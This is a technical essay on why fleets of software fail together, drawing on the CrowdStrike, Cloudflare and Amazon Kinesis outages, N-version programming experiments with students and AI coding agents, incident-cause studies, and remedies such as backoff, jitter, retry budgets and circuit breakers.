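Callers did have access to different equipment through AT&T's competitors, but AT&T's operators at first refused to give out the numbers needed to reach them. AT&T's chairman admitted that this was a mistake in the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990). The competitors probably couldn't have taken all the calls anyway. If AT&T carried 70% of the national traffic and half of its calls failed, the competitors would have had to carry 65% of the total instead of 30%,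 more than twice their usual load.

Microsoft's outage comes close to a direct test of whether a second design helps, because the company already had a second gateway of a different design. Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and the Office apps moved to other paths, and Infoblox found that their traffic kept to its normal daily pattern while Exchange traffic collapsed. Features that depended on Exchange still failed. Exchange could not leave the faulty gateway "for scale reasons", as quoted by Office Watch, which suggests that the alternative lacked the capacity. The extra Teams traffic had come from the second gateway, so having two systems helped to trigger the Exchange failure even though it protected Teams.

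If a fleet is using a fraction *u* of its capacity, servers with different software must make up at least a fraction *u* of the fleet to handle all the work when the defective servers fail. Suppose half the Exchange gateway had run software without the defect and the whole gateway had been at 60% of its capacity. If every defective server had locked up, the other half would have faced a load of 120% of its capacity. If those servers had rejected the excess without locking up, about five in six requests would still have gone through.

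## One defect in every copy

A second design protects a fleet only against defects that the two designs don't share. Copies of one program share all their defects, so adding more of them does almost nothing to prevent a common-mode failure.

Suppose each server has a probability *p* of one in a thousand of failing on any given day. If *n* servers fail independently, the chance that they all fail on the same day is *p*^*n*, which for three servers is one in a billion. If the failures come from a shared defect instead, and the same input reaches every server, the chance is still one in a thousand, however many servers the fleet has.

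Real fleets face both risks. Let *c* be the chance that a shared defect takes down every copy, and *q* the chance that a copy fails for some reason of its own. The chance of losing all *n* copies is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*n*

If *c* is one in 10,000 and *q* is one in 1,000, a single server fails on about 11 days in 10,000. A second server reduces this to slightly more than one day in 10,000. After that, extra servers make practically no difference, because the shared defect causes almost all the remaining failures.

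### CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can halt the whole machine.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small data files with rules for detecting new kinds of attack. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told Congress that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each one to all customers in one session (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, hearing record, 2025).

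In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a feature for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 fields for a rule to examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The mismatch was harmless as long as no rule examined the 21st field. In tests, engineers had put a wildcard there, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. The feature also passed a stress test on March 5. CrowdStrike then released four rules for it in March and April, again with wildcards in that field, and they all worked.

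On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. Its Content Validator program checked them against the feature's definition, which listed 21 fields, and approved them. Engineers did not run the new rules on a sensor before release. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes this to the March stress test, trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier rules. All three were weaker evidence than they appeared, because none had involved reading the 21st value.

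The sensor kept the 20 values as a row of addresses in memory. When it had to check the 21st, it read past the end of the row, an error called an out-of-bounds read, and treated whatever was there as an address. That address did not point to valid memory, and because the error happened in the kernel, Windows crashed. A check that the requested position was within the row would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

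CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Only Windows machines that were online during that time and had a recent enough sensor could receive it. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected.

Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. It did not explain how it reached this figure. Microsoft later examined crash reports that customers had chosen to share, but said these covered only a subset of the affected machines, as quoted in Dark Reading's *Microsoft Talks Kernel Drivers Post CrowdStrike Outage*.

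The damage was out of proportion to that 1%, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. At the hearing, members of Congress described grounded flights, canceled surgeries and emergency calls that did not go through. They also cited an insurance company's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

#### Recovery by hand

Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. The sensor loads early when a computer starts, so many machines restarted, read the same file and crashed again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart them anyway, since a machine might download the corrected file before it crashed. It recommended using a network cable rather than Wi-Fi because a wired machine gets online considerably faster.

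If that didn't work, someone had to repair the machine by hand. For a virtual server, one method was to detach its disk, attach the disk to a working server, delete the faulty file and move the disk back. Machines with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key. In a letter, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) cited reports that the repairs could take days and millions of hours of labor. The labor figure is plausible, since 15 minutes for each of 8.5 million machines comes to about 2.1 million hours.

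CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22, which Meyers said accounted for most of the recovery. By July 29, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, a difference within normal weekly variation.

### Whether this was a coordination failure

There is a good case that the crashes were not a coordination failure, because the file would have been unsafe to read no matter which machine went first.

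Spreading out the downloads could still have spared many of them. If the same 8.5 million machines had fetched the file at times spread evenly over a day, and CrowdStrike had still withdrawn it after 78 minutes, only about 460,000 would have received it. But the others would have been safe only because engineers had removed the file first, and every machine that read it would still have crashed. Timing affects how many copies a shared defect reaches, whereas in a retry storm it can determine whether there is any failure at all.

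The case for calling it a coordination failure rests on the repairs that followed. Millions of machines had to be fixed at once, but the number of technicians was limited. A technician who could have fixed one computer in a morning might have faced a thousand. The machines therefore delayed one another's repairs, much like requests in a server's queue.

The organizations that used the machines also depended on one another and on many internal systems that had to agree. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. Fortune (2024) reports that the airline attributed its slow recovery to a system that processes changes to flights and crews. Without it, Delta could not get its planes and staff to the same places. A lawyer for CrowdStrike pointed out that other airlines had recovered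 much faster, so the crash alone cannot explain why Delta's disruption lasted so long.

It seems that the crashes were a common-mode failure and that coordination problems prolonged the recovery. Backoff and jitter would not have stopped the sensor from reading past the end of the row, but a staged release would have limited how many machines were affected.

### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its services estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot, using a machine-learning model that examines about 60 traits, called features. A file listing these features goes to every machine in Cloudflare's network, and a database query produces a new version every five minutes. Cloudflare distributes the file quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. CrowdStrike sent out detection rules so often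 for the same reason.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database to make it more secure. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that this change caused the query to include a second set of tables and list many features more than once. The software that read the file had reserved memory for at most 200 features. The new file exceeded this limit, and the program that routes customers' traffic stopped with an error.

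Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, says the file doubled in size. That doesn't quite fit the other numbers, since the number of features must have more than tripled to go from 60 to over 200. Either way, every machine had the same file and the same limit.

Engineers at first suspected an attack rather than a shared defect, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. They were updating the database gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part, so every five minutes the whole network could receive either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also happened to go down, which added to the suspicion.

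Cloudflare stopped distributing new files at 14:24, about three hours after the first errors, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 after it installed an older file. The rest of the recovery took until 17:06. During that time, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded Cloudflare's customer dashboard. As with CrowdStrike, a defect that needed no interaction between machines led to a second failure caused by such interaction.

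Cloudflare was replacing its routing program at the time, so some customers were on a new version and others on an old one. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero. The zero scores caused trouble only for customers who used them, for example to block suspected bots. During the outage, engineers used this difference between versions to reduce the damage by moving two internal services back to an older version.

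Less than three weeks later, on December 5, the old version failed this time. Cloudflare explains that its engineers had switched off a testing tool, which exposed a bug in the old program's rules module. The change reached the entire fleet within seconds, and the outage affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Having two versions made both outages less severe, but it also exposed customers to the defects of both programs.

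### Amazon Kinesis, November 25, 2020

A shared limit can also depend on the size of the fleet. Kinesis is an AWS service that processes streams of data as they arrive. Its front end, a fleet of many thousands of servers, directs each request to the back-end machines holding the relevant stream. To do this, every server needs a map of the back end, which it builds partly from messages exchanged with the other front-end servers.

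AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) explains that each front-end server kept a separate thread for every other one. A thread is a sequence of work that a computer runs alongside others, and the operating system limits how many it allows. Suppose that limit is *T*, a server uses *b* threads for its other work, and the fleet has *N* servers. The fleet is safe only if

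*b* + (*N* − 1) ≤ *T*

In a hypothetical fleet, each server can run 10,000 threads and uses one for every other server and 1,000 for other work. The fleet can therefore have at most 9,001 servers. Adding one more puts all 9,002 over the limit. No server can take over from the rest, because they have all run out of threads for the same reason.

AWS began adding a fairly small number of servers at 2:44 a.m. Pacific time and finished at 3:47. Existing servers took up to an hour to discover the new ones and start threads for them. The first alarms went off at 5:15. By then, servers throughout the fleet were failing to complete their maps and could not direct requests.

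The engineers suspected the new servers and began removing them as a precaution, but many of the errors seemed unrelated. For a while, they mainly suspected a memory shortage. They confirmed the real cause at 9:39. They did not want to raise the thread limit without testing, and since the extra servers were gone, they restarted the fleet with the old limit.

The restart took over 12 hours. A server needs the same resources to build its map and to answer requests, so bringing back too many at once would have slowed them down. Automatic checks might then have marked them unhealthy and removed them, delaying the recovery. Engineers could therefore add only a few hundred servers an hour, and Kinesis did not fully recover until 10:23 p.m.

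The Kinesis failure is hard to classify as either a common-mode failure or a coordination failure. Every server had the same thread limit and exceeded it for the same reason, but a server running alone would never have come close to it. Staggering the servers' work would not have helped, because the threads stayed open. The number of servers caused the failure, and operators normally add servers to make a service more reliable.

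The outage also triggered a latent bug in Cognito, an AWS service that handles logins. Cognito sent data to Kinesis for analysis but was supposed to keep working without it. The bug was in the code that stored unsent data, and as the outage went on, Cognito's servers began to get stuck. AWS's tool for updating its public status page required a Cognito login, so the company had to use a slower backup.

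### Independent programmers, similar mistakes

An obvious remedy for a shared defect is to have different people independently write programs for the same job. In this method, called N-version programming, each program receives the same input and the system uses the answer that most of them give. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two will fail on the same input about three times in a million.

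*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to examine up to 100 radar points, test them against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Once each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

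The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of inputs. The researchers could calculate from each program's failure rate how often two or more should fail on the same input by chance. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts this expected number at 127. In fact, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight failed.

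As far as anyone could tell, the students had not copied from one another, and every shared fault found in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities. Some of the mistakes were natural. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

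Programs can fail together even if their programmers don't influence each other, because some inputs may be harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, each programmer has an even chance of mishandling it, and nobody gets the easy ones wrong. Each program then fails on one input in 2,000. Two programs fail together on one input in 4,000, which is 1,000 times as often as the one in 4 million expected if their failures were independent.

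Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had used one fairly small problem, that most of the students had little professional experience, and that the finding did not mean N-version programming never works. They still recommended postponing its use where failures could kill people until there was more evidence. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

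Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software. Twenty-three models each wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to the main trial. The failures again overlapped far more than chance would predict.

| Results over one million inputs | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
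|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail by chance | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs that vote | 37 | 131 |

The two averages for 1986 follow from Knight and Leveson's published counts, assuming that a group of three fails whenever at least two of its members do. Voting cut the failures of the students' programs by a factor of about 19. This is a large gain, but if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed only about once in a million inputs.

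The agents' programs gained less from voting. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents, and 68% of the possible groups of three had no failures. But one very bad program accounts for over half of the failures by individual programs. Without it, a single program would average about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for a group of three.

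Many of the agents had made the same mistake. Two of the conditions required the smallest circle that covers three points, but their programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. Programs with this fault appeared in all three languages and came from several companies' models. No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs, but the averages imply that nearly every group that failed at all came close to that number.

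Both experiments suggest that diversity is worth having, but that nobody should multiply failure probabilities as if the programs failed independently. It is also very hard to measure how much protection a particular set of programs gives when the required failure rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low rates. For example, a system that must fail less than once in a billion hours would need roughly 100,000 years of testing on a single machine.

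Knight and Leveson thought random differences between programmers might not be enough. They noted that hardware designers look for ways redundant parts could fail together, then change the designs to remove those weaknesses. They suggested that software might need something similar. For the launch program, this could mean giving each team a different method for the circle calculation instead of a different programming language.

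Some systems use a second program to detect errors instead of outvoting them. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which had two different programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If the programs' results differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Two programs are enough because the system doesn't have to determine which one is right, but it still misses any error that both make in the same way.

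## How often interaction between components is to blame

The outages described so far show that fleets can fail because of how their parts affect one another, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers collect a large set of incidents and sort them by cause. Some use the reports companies publish after major outages, and others use a company's internal records. The share of incidents they attribute to interaction between components ranges from about 3% to 27%, largely because the researchers count different things.

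### Counts from public reports

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public reports from large cloud providers and smaller organizations for metastable failures. They looked for signs of a trigger and a loop, and for typical remedies such as turning requests away. They found 21 metastable failures in over 600 reports (the figure in their conference slides), or at most 3.5%. Their paper's total of 22, from 11 organizations, apparently includes the failure they studied inside Twitter.

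The share was much higher among the most serious outages. At least four (27%) of 15 major AWS outages in about a decade were metastable, and retries sustained all four. The sample is small, so if we treat the 15 as a random draw from the outages AWS might have had, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

The count also depends on judgment. Huang and colleagues marked several of the 21 cases as only plausible because the reports left out details. They counted the AWS outage of December 2021, although the congestion may not have outlasted its trigger. They may also have missed some cases, because they looked for overload, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that metastable failures can have other symptoms.

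Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, counted a different kind of interaction. They examined 55 public incident reports: 20 recent ones from Google Cloud, 20 from Microsoft Azure, and all 15 of AWS's summaries of its major incidents. In 11 of the 55, or 20%, the cause was a mismatch between two separately maintained systems that each worked as specified.

In one of these incidents, a monitoring tool that was no longer registered reported that Google's user-ID system was using zero resources. A separate quota system treated the zero as the expected load and cut the user-ID system's resources, which disrupted YouTube and Gmail. It was reasonable for a monitor that had stopped measuring to report zero and for a quota system to cut an unused quota.

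Tang and colleagues leave out dependency failures, in which one system breaks by itself and takes down others that need it, and cases where systems on the same machines compete for hardware. Their 20% is therefore a fairly strict count of one type of interaction and does not measure several others.

The largest public study, *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016), covers 597 outages at 32 popular services between 2009 and 2015. The researchers worked from news stories and company reports, and could find a cause for only 242 of the outages. Excess load contributed to 31 outages, and the failure of another service to 28.

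The paper gives these as 9% and 8%, which are shares of the 340 causes the researchers recorded. An outage could have more than one cause. The figures are 13% and 12% of the 242 outages with a known cause, and both are about 5% of all 597 outages.

Neither category matches interaction very well. Excess load includes ordinary surges, such as the rush of messages on New Year's Eve, as well as what the researchers call a "recovery storm", in which an attempt to recover creates more load. In one Google outage, a load balancer misclassified heavy traffic as an attack and made some visitors solve a puzzle to prove they were human. The puzzles caused client programs to retry, which added to the traffic. The researchers describe several such storms but don't count them separately. The category for other services includes simple cases such as a cut fiber-optic cable at an internet provider.

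### Counts from companies' own records

Internal records include incidents that never make the news. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, which are the analyses engineers write after an incident. It attributes 16.9% of outages to "complex system behaviors". That term sounds close to interaction between components, but the published table doesn't define it. Software was the largest category, at 41%, and may well include some interaction failures.

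*What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, examines severe incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to a 2019 blog summary of the same title, software bugs caused 112 severe incidents between March and September 2018, about 40% of the total. Timing problems accounted for 13% of the 112, or about 5% of all severe incidents. Many were races between separate machines over stored data such as firewall rules, much like the race between Amazon's DNS enactors.

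Another 21% of the bugs, or about 8% of all severe incidents, came from conflicting assumptions about data formats. For example, a service that used to return an empty list when it found nothing might start returning an error and break the programs that call it. Nearly all of these bugs involved more than one process or machine.

The largest group, at 31%, was faulty error handling. Error handlers overreacted in about a third of the incidents they contributed to. Some of those overreactions may have spread problems between components, as Amazon's health checks did in 2025, but the category doesn't separate them from the rest.

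Timing bugs probably make up a smaller share at Microsoft than they would at many companies. Its engineers use specialized tools to find races before release, so the study counts only the races those tools missed.

*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) studies severe incidents in a large service, which Satarin (2023), in a talk of the same title, identifies as Microsoft Teams. By Satarin's summary, 16.4% of the 152 incidents were dependency failures, the category that Tang and colleagues exclude. Code bugs caused 27% and configuration mistakes 12.5%. The seven categories add up to 100%, so each incident was assigned exactly one cause. None of the categories is for feedback loops, so a retry storm would have had to be filed under another one.

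Newer work has not settled the question. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of roughly 1,800 studies, discusses 11 that examined real failures. The causes identified in those 11 include complex dependencies and faulty automation, but according to the survey, results from different studies are not comparable.

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) may allow a better count. It contains 950 incident reports from five cloud services, and 911 of the reports include a cause. The collection covers cascading failures and service dependencies. But 429 of the reports come from Atlassian, so a simple percentage would largely reflect Atlassian's incidents. AWS is missing because it had published only 17 reports.

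### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

| Study | Incidents | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Over 600 public reports | Metastable failures | 21 (at most 3.5%) |
| Huang and colleagues | 15 major AWS outages | Metastable failures | At least 4 (27%) |
| Tang and colleagues | 55 public reports | Mismatches between different systems | 11 (20%) |
| Gunawi and colleagues | 242 outages with a known cause, out of 597 | Excess load | 31 (13%) |
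| Gunawi and colleagues | The same 242 | Failure of another service | 28 (12%) |
| Google | Thousands of internal postmortems | "Complex system behaviors" | 17% |
| Liu and colleagues | About 280 severe incidents, 112 of them from bugs | Timing bugs | About 5% of the 280 |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 280 | Conflicting data formats | About 8% of the 280 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 152 severe incidents | Failure of another service | 25 (16%) |

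An average or sum of these figures would mean little, partly because the samples overlap. The 15 AWS outages in the study by Huang and colleagues are probably much the same as the 15 in the study by Tang and colleagues, and one outage could count as both a metastable failure and a mismatch between systems.

Public reports also overrepresent large outages at popular services. In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) point out that operators rarely disclose every failure and that their incentives affect what they report. Gunawi and colleagues found that well-known services got more headlines and tended to be more open about what had gone wrong.

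Missing causes are an even bigger problem. Gunawi and colleagues had no cause for 355 of the 597 outages. Excess load contributed to 5% of the 597 if it played no part in any of those 355, and to 65% if it played a part in all of them. The true share is surely well inside that range, but the data alone can't narrow it.

Internal studies tend to drop unexplained incidents. Ghosh and colleagues left out about 35% of incidents because the postmortems were incomplete. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers Microsoft's AI services, also selected severe incidents with detailed explanations. This could make the studies undercount interaction failures, because a failure with no broken component is harder to explain than a bug in one program.

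Estimates vary widely even for a familiar category such as human error. Gupta (2025), in *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, cites an estimate that human error causes 85% of data center outages, while Gunawi and colleagues put it at 4% of known causes. The estimates cover different kinds of outage, but definitions also matter. Gunawi and colleagues recorded human error only when a report explicitly mentioned it. If a report blamed "a configuration problem", they recorded that and did not guess whether a person had caused it.

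### When the trigger gets the blame

People who have to name one root cause for a metastable failure often choose the trigger over the loop. The trigger comes first, it is usually a specific mistake, and an engineer can fix it. Huang and colleagues think this is why engineers usually start recovery with the trigger.

About 45% of the triggers were either engineers' errors, such as faulty releases, or unnoticed bugs. A study that recorded only triggers would have classified those failures as bugs or configuration problems, and its statistics would not have included the loops.

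In April 2011, AWS operators made a mistake while shifting network traffic, and many storage machines then tried to copy their data at once. When they found no free space, they kept trying, which overloaded the system further. Huang and colleagues classify the outage as a metastable failure, triggered by a network change and sustained by retries. Gunawi and colleagues use it as an example of human error, misconfiguration, software bugs and excess load. All of these descriptions are accurate, but a study that recorded only one cause per incident would have left out the others.

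Google's figures avoid some of this confusion because they list triggers and root causes separately. New software triggered 37% of its outages and new configurations 31%, so about two-thirds began with a deliberate change. Google attributes 17% of the outages to complex system behaviors, a root cause that would not appear if it had recorded only triggers.

Researchers can also disagree about what a report gives as the cause. Tran and colleagues had two people independently mark the summary, root cause and remedy in each report. Their agreement was around 0.9 for Google and Microsoft but only about 0.63 for GitHub and Atlassian, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The two people only had to find the cause in the text, which should be easier than deciding whether a feedback loop was at work.

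### Identical copies or different systems

None of the figures in the table isolates interaction among identical components. Tang and colleagues define interaction failures most clearly, but they count only failures between different systems. Their definition would exclude the race between Amazon's DNS enactors, because the three enactors were copies of one program within a single system.

The conflicting data formats at Microsoft also point to differences between components. Copies of the same version normally use the same format. Formats can differ while a fleet is partway through an update, but then the copies are no longer identical. The timing bugs could involve identical copies or different programs, and the published percentages don't separate the two cases.

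Gunawi and colleagues give several examples of shared defects, which they call "cascading bugs", but no total. In one case, the same timeout bug crashed many machines that were supposed to back one another up. Most of these bugs would be common-mode failures rather than failures of interaction.

Retries sustained 12 of the 21 failures that Huang and colleagues found in public reports. This is the closest thing to a figure for identical copies, but the clients in a retry storm may be different programs, and a retry loop doesn't need many clients.

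Tang and colleagues describe a case with only two programs. Flink processes streams of data, and YARN allocates computing resources. Flink asked YARN for resources every half second. When Flink asked for a lot, YARN took longer than half a second to respond, so Flink repeated all its outstanding requests and added new ones. The total rose above 4,000 requests and overloaded YARN. This loop came from a mismatch between two different systems, so not every retry storm is evidence about fleets of identical components.

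### A rough estimate

A reasonable estimate is that interaction plays a major part in a quarter to a half of the worst outages. The lower figure is the share of major AWS outages that were metastable. The upper figure adds the 20% share of mismatches found by Tang and colleagues, assuming no overlap. Both samples are small and most of the reports come from three companies, so the true share could be as low as 10% or somewhat above half.

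For incidents in general, the share is probably lower, perhaps 5% to 20%. The low end is close to the share of timing bugs at Azure, and the high end is a little above Google's figure for complex system behaviors. This estimate is even less certain, because the Azure figure leaves out overload and Google's category is vague. It also may not apply to minor incidents, which most of these studies exclude.

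Interaction between components probably accounts for a higher share of the worst outages, because a metastable failure can last long after its trigger is gone. The median duration was about five and a half hours among the 18 public cases for which Huang and colleagues list one, compared with 106 minutes for the mismatches that Tang and colleagues found.

Some of the difference may still come from the quality of the reports. AWS explains its major outages in unusual detail, which makes loops easier to spot. Outside those 15 outages, Huang and colleagues found metastable failures in fewer than 3% of the reports. But many companies publish only a few sentences about an incident, which could easily leave out a loop.

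## What engineers do about it, and what the remedies cost

Engineers can seldom predict which interaction will cause their next outage, so they try to weaken each mechanism behind such failures. These remedies add delay, require spare capacity or make the system more complex. Several of the outages described above hit services that already used them.

### Spreading retries over time

Exponential backoff usually sets the wait before retry *n*, counting from zero, at

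*e* = min(*cap*, *base* × 2^*n*)

where *base* is the first wait and *cap* is the longest one allowed. With a base of one second and a cap of 30, the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 30 seconds.

Backoff alone doesn't separate identical clients. Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java* gives the example of 500 copies of a program that time out together. They calculate the same waits, so all 500 retry after one second, again after three and again after seven. The bursts of retries get farther apart, but they shrink only if the service answers some of the requests.

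Jitter adds randomness to the wait, and programmers commonly choose among three versions:

| Method | Wait | Shortest possible wait |
|---|---|---|
| No jitter | Exactly *e* | *e* |
| Full jitter | Random, from 0 to *e* | 0 |
| Equal jitter | Random, from *e*/2 to *e* | *e*/2 |
| Decorrelated jitter | Random, from *base* to three times the previous wait, up to *cap* | *base* |

In *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (Amazon, 2015), Brooker compared these methods in a simulation. Many clients tried to update the same data, and an update succeeded only if no other client had changed the data since the client read it. If 100 clients act in step, one succeeds in each round and the rest start over, so they need 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 attempts to make 100 updates.

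Redisson, which makes client software for databases, quotes a passage that calls backoff without jitter "the clear loser" because it took more work and more time. Pan (2026), in *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s*, adds that it did too badly to stay on the comparison charts. Full jitter needed the least work, according to the hosting company Vercel, while decorrelated jitter finished slightly sooner. Equal jitter took much longer than full jitter. Redisson still uses equal jitter by default, arguing that full jitter can produce a wait close to zero, which is too short if a database machine is handing over to its replacement.

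Jitter's main drawback is that some clients wait even though the server could have answered them at once. Randomness also makes faults harder to diagnose. For scheduled jobs, Amazon therefore gives each machine its own fixed delay instead of choosing a new random one each time. If the jobs overload something, they do so in the same pattern every time, which engineers can recognize.

Jitter can also be missing without anyone noticing. Redisson checked the source code of several database clients and found that one, Lettuce, reconnects after exactly the same waits on every machine. An outdated setting in Redisson's own software silently turns off both the growth and the randomness of the waits. Pan points out that servers can undo jitter too. If a server sends 80 clients a 30-second wait and they follow it exactly, they all return at once, so clients should treat the 30 seconds as a minimum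 and add a random delay. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* warns that a fix to a faulty client may take weeks to reach millions of phones, because users have to install it.

### When backoff only postpones the load

With backoff, the 1,000 clients in the opening example, which had a timeout of five seconds, would have recovered. If all of them are stuck and each waits an average of *w* seconds before retrying, they send 1,000/(5 + *w*) requests a second. This falls below the server's capacity of 100 once *w* exceeds five seconds. With full jitter and a base of one second, the average wait before the fifth retry is eight seconds, so the clients send about 77 requests a second and the queue begins to shrink. But if the wait were capped at eight seconds, its average could never exceed four seconds, and the clients would keep sending 111 requests a second, which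 is above the server's capacity.

The method works here because there are only 1,000 clients and a waiting client makes no new requests. Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, contrasts this with a website that a million customers each visit about once a day. Customers who arrive during an overload don't know that others are waiting, so making those others wait longer doesn't reduce arrivals.

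Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and 120 new customers arrive every second. The backlog grows by 20 customers a second however long they wait between attempts, so after ten minutes 12,000 are waiting to try again. If arrivals then fall to 80 a second, the server needs at least another ten minutes to clear the backlog, unless people give up. Brooker notes that postponed retries can delay recovery in this way. In a simulation of a long overload, Brooker also found that backoff had almost no effect on the extra load from retries when the supply of clients was unlimited. A single program can act like an unlimited supply of clients if it starts a new thread for every request without waiting for earlier ones to finish.

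Clients can do better if they also adjust to the server's responses. Farkiani, Liu and Crowley (2025), in *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting*, tested clients that shared a limit of 80 requests a minute, plus a reserve of 100 for bursts. In one version, each client sent faster after a success and halved its rate after a rejection. With five clients and 800 requests, this cut rejections by 70% compared with randomized backoff, but the job took 13% longer. In a second version, a separate server also told each client how busy the others were. Rejections fell by 97%, and the job took 20% longer. That server always responded in the tests, but a real one might not during an outage.

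### Limits on retries

Besides using backoff to control when clients retry, engineers can set a retry budget to control how much they retry. Google's *Handling Overload* describes two limits. A client attempts any request at most three times, and it retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. With the first limit alone, a widespread failure can raise the load to just under three times its normal level. Adding the second limit keeps the load to about 1.1 times normal.

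Under the formula given earlier for the safe limit, *C*/(1 + *k*), a server whose clients retry twice is certain to recover only if its normal load is below a third of its capacity. The 10% budget raises that limit to *C*/1.1, or 91% of capacity. Few other remedies achieve so much with so little code, but the calculation covers only the load from retries. An emptied cache or slow memory cleanup could still keep the server overloaded.

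A retry budget hurts users whose requests fail for reasons other than overload. If 30% of requests fail because some servers are broken, most of the failed requests would succeed on a second attempt, but the budget allows retries for only about a third of them.

Budgets are also weak in a fleet of many small clients, because each client can count only its own requests. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated a common kind of budget, the token bucket, in which each retry uses a token and each success adds a fraction of one, such as a tenth. When Brooker divided the same traffic among more and smaller clients, up to 1,000 of them, the clients came to behave as if they had no budget, because each started with a full bucket and few sent enough requests to empty it. If each bucket holds ten tokens, 1,000 clients can send 10,000 retries before the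 limit takes full effect.

To stop retries from multiplying through layers of programs, Google allows retries only from the layer directly above the overloaded one. If those retries fail, that layer passes up an error that means "don't retry". This works only if every program in the stack recognizes the error.

A circuit breaker is a more drastic remedy that stops sending requests altogether when the share of recent failures passes a threshold. The client gets an error at once instead of tying up memory while it waits, and a website may be able to load without the feature that failed. But many failures are partial. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, imagines a database that stores names on three machines according to their first letter. If the machine for A to H is overloaded, a breaker that trips also blocks requests for Jane and Tracy, whose records are on healthy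 machines, while a breaker that doesn't trip does nothing to help.

Circuit breakers can be less disruptive if they block retries but not first attempts. In Brooker's simulation, such breakers added no load at high failure rates. But with many small clients, they tripped too early, while token buckets reacted too late. Amazon prefers token buckets, arguing that a system that switches between two modes is hard to test and may take much longer to recover.

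### Turning work away

Some clients may not hold back, so servers may also have to reject requests, which engineers call load shedding. Some users then get no answer so that the rest can get theirs in time. Charapko (2024), in *It is OK to be Metastable*, accepts this tradeoff and argues that operators can run a system in the vulnerable state if they design it to withstand common triggers and protect its weakest components. These are often databases, which are harder to expand quickly than programs that store no data.

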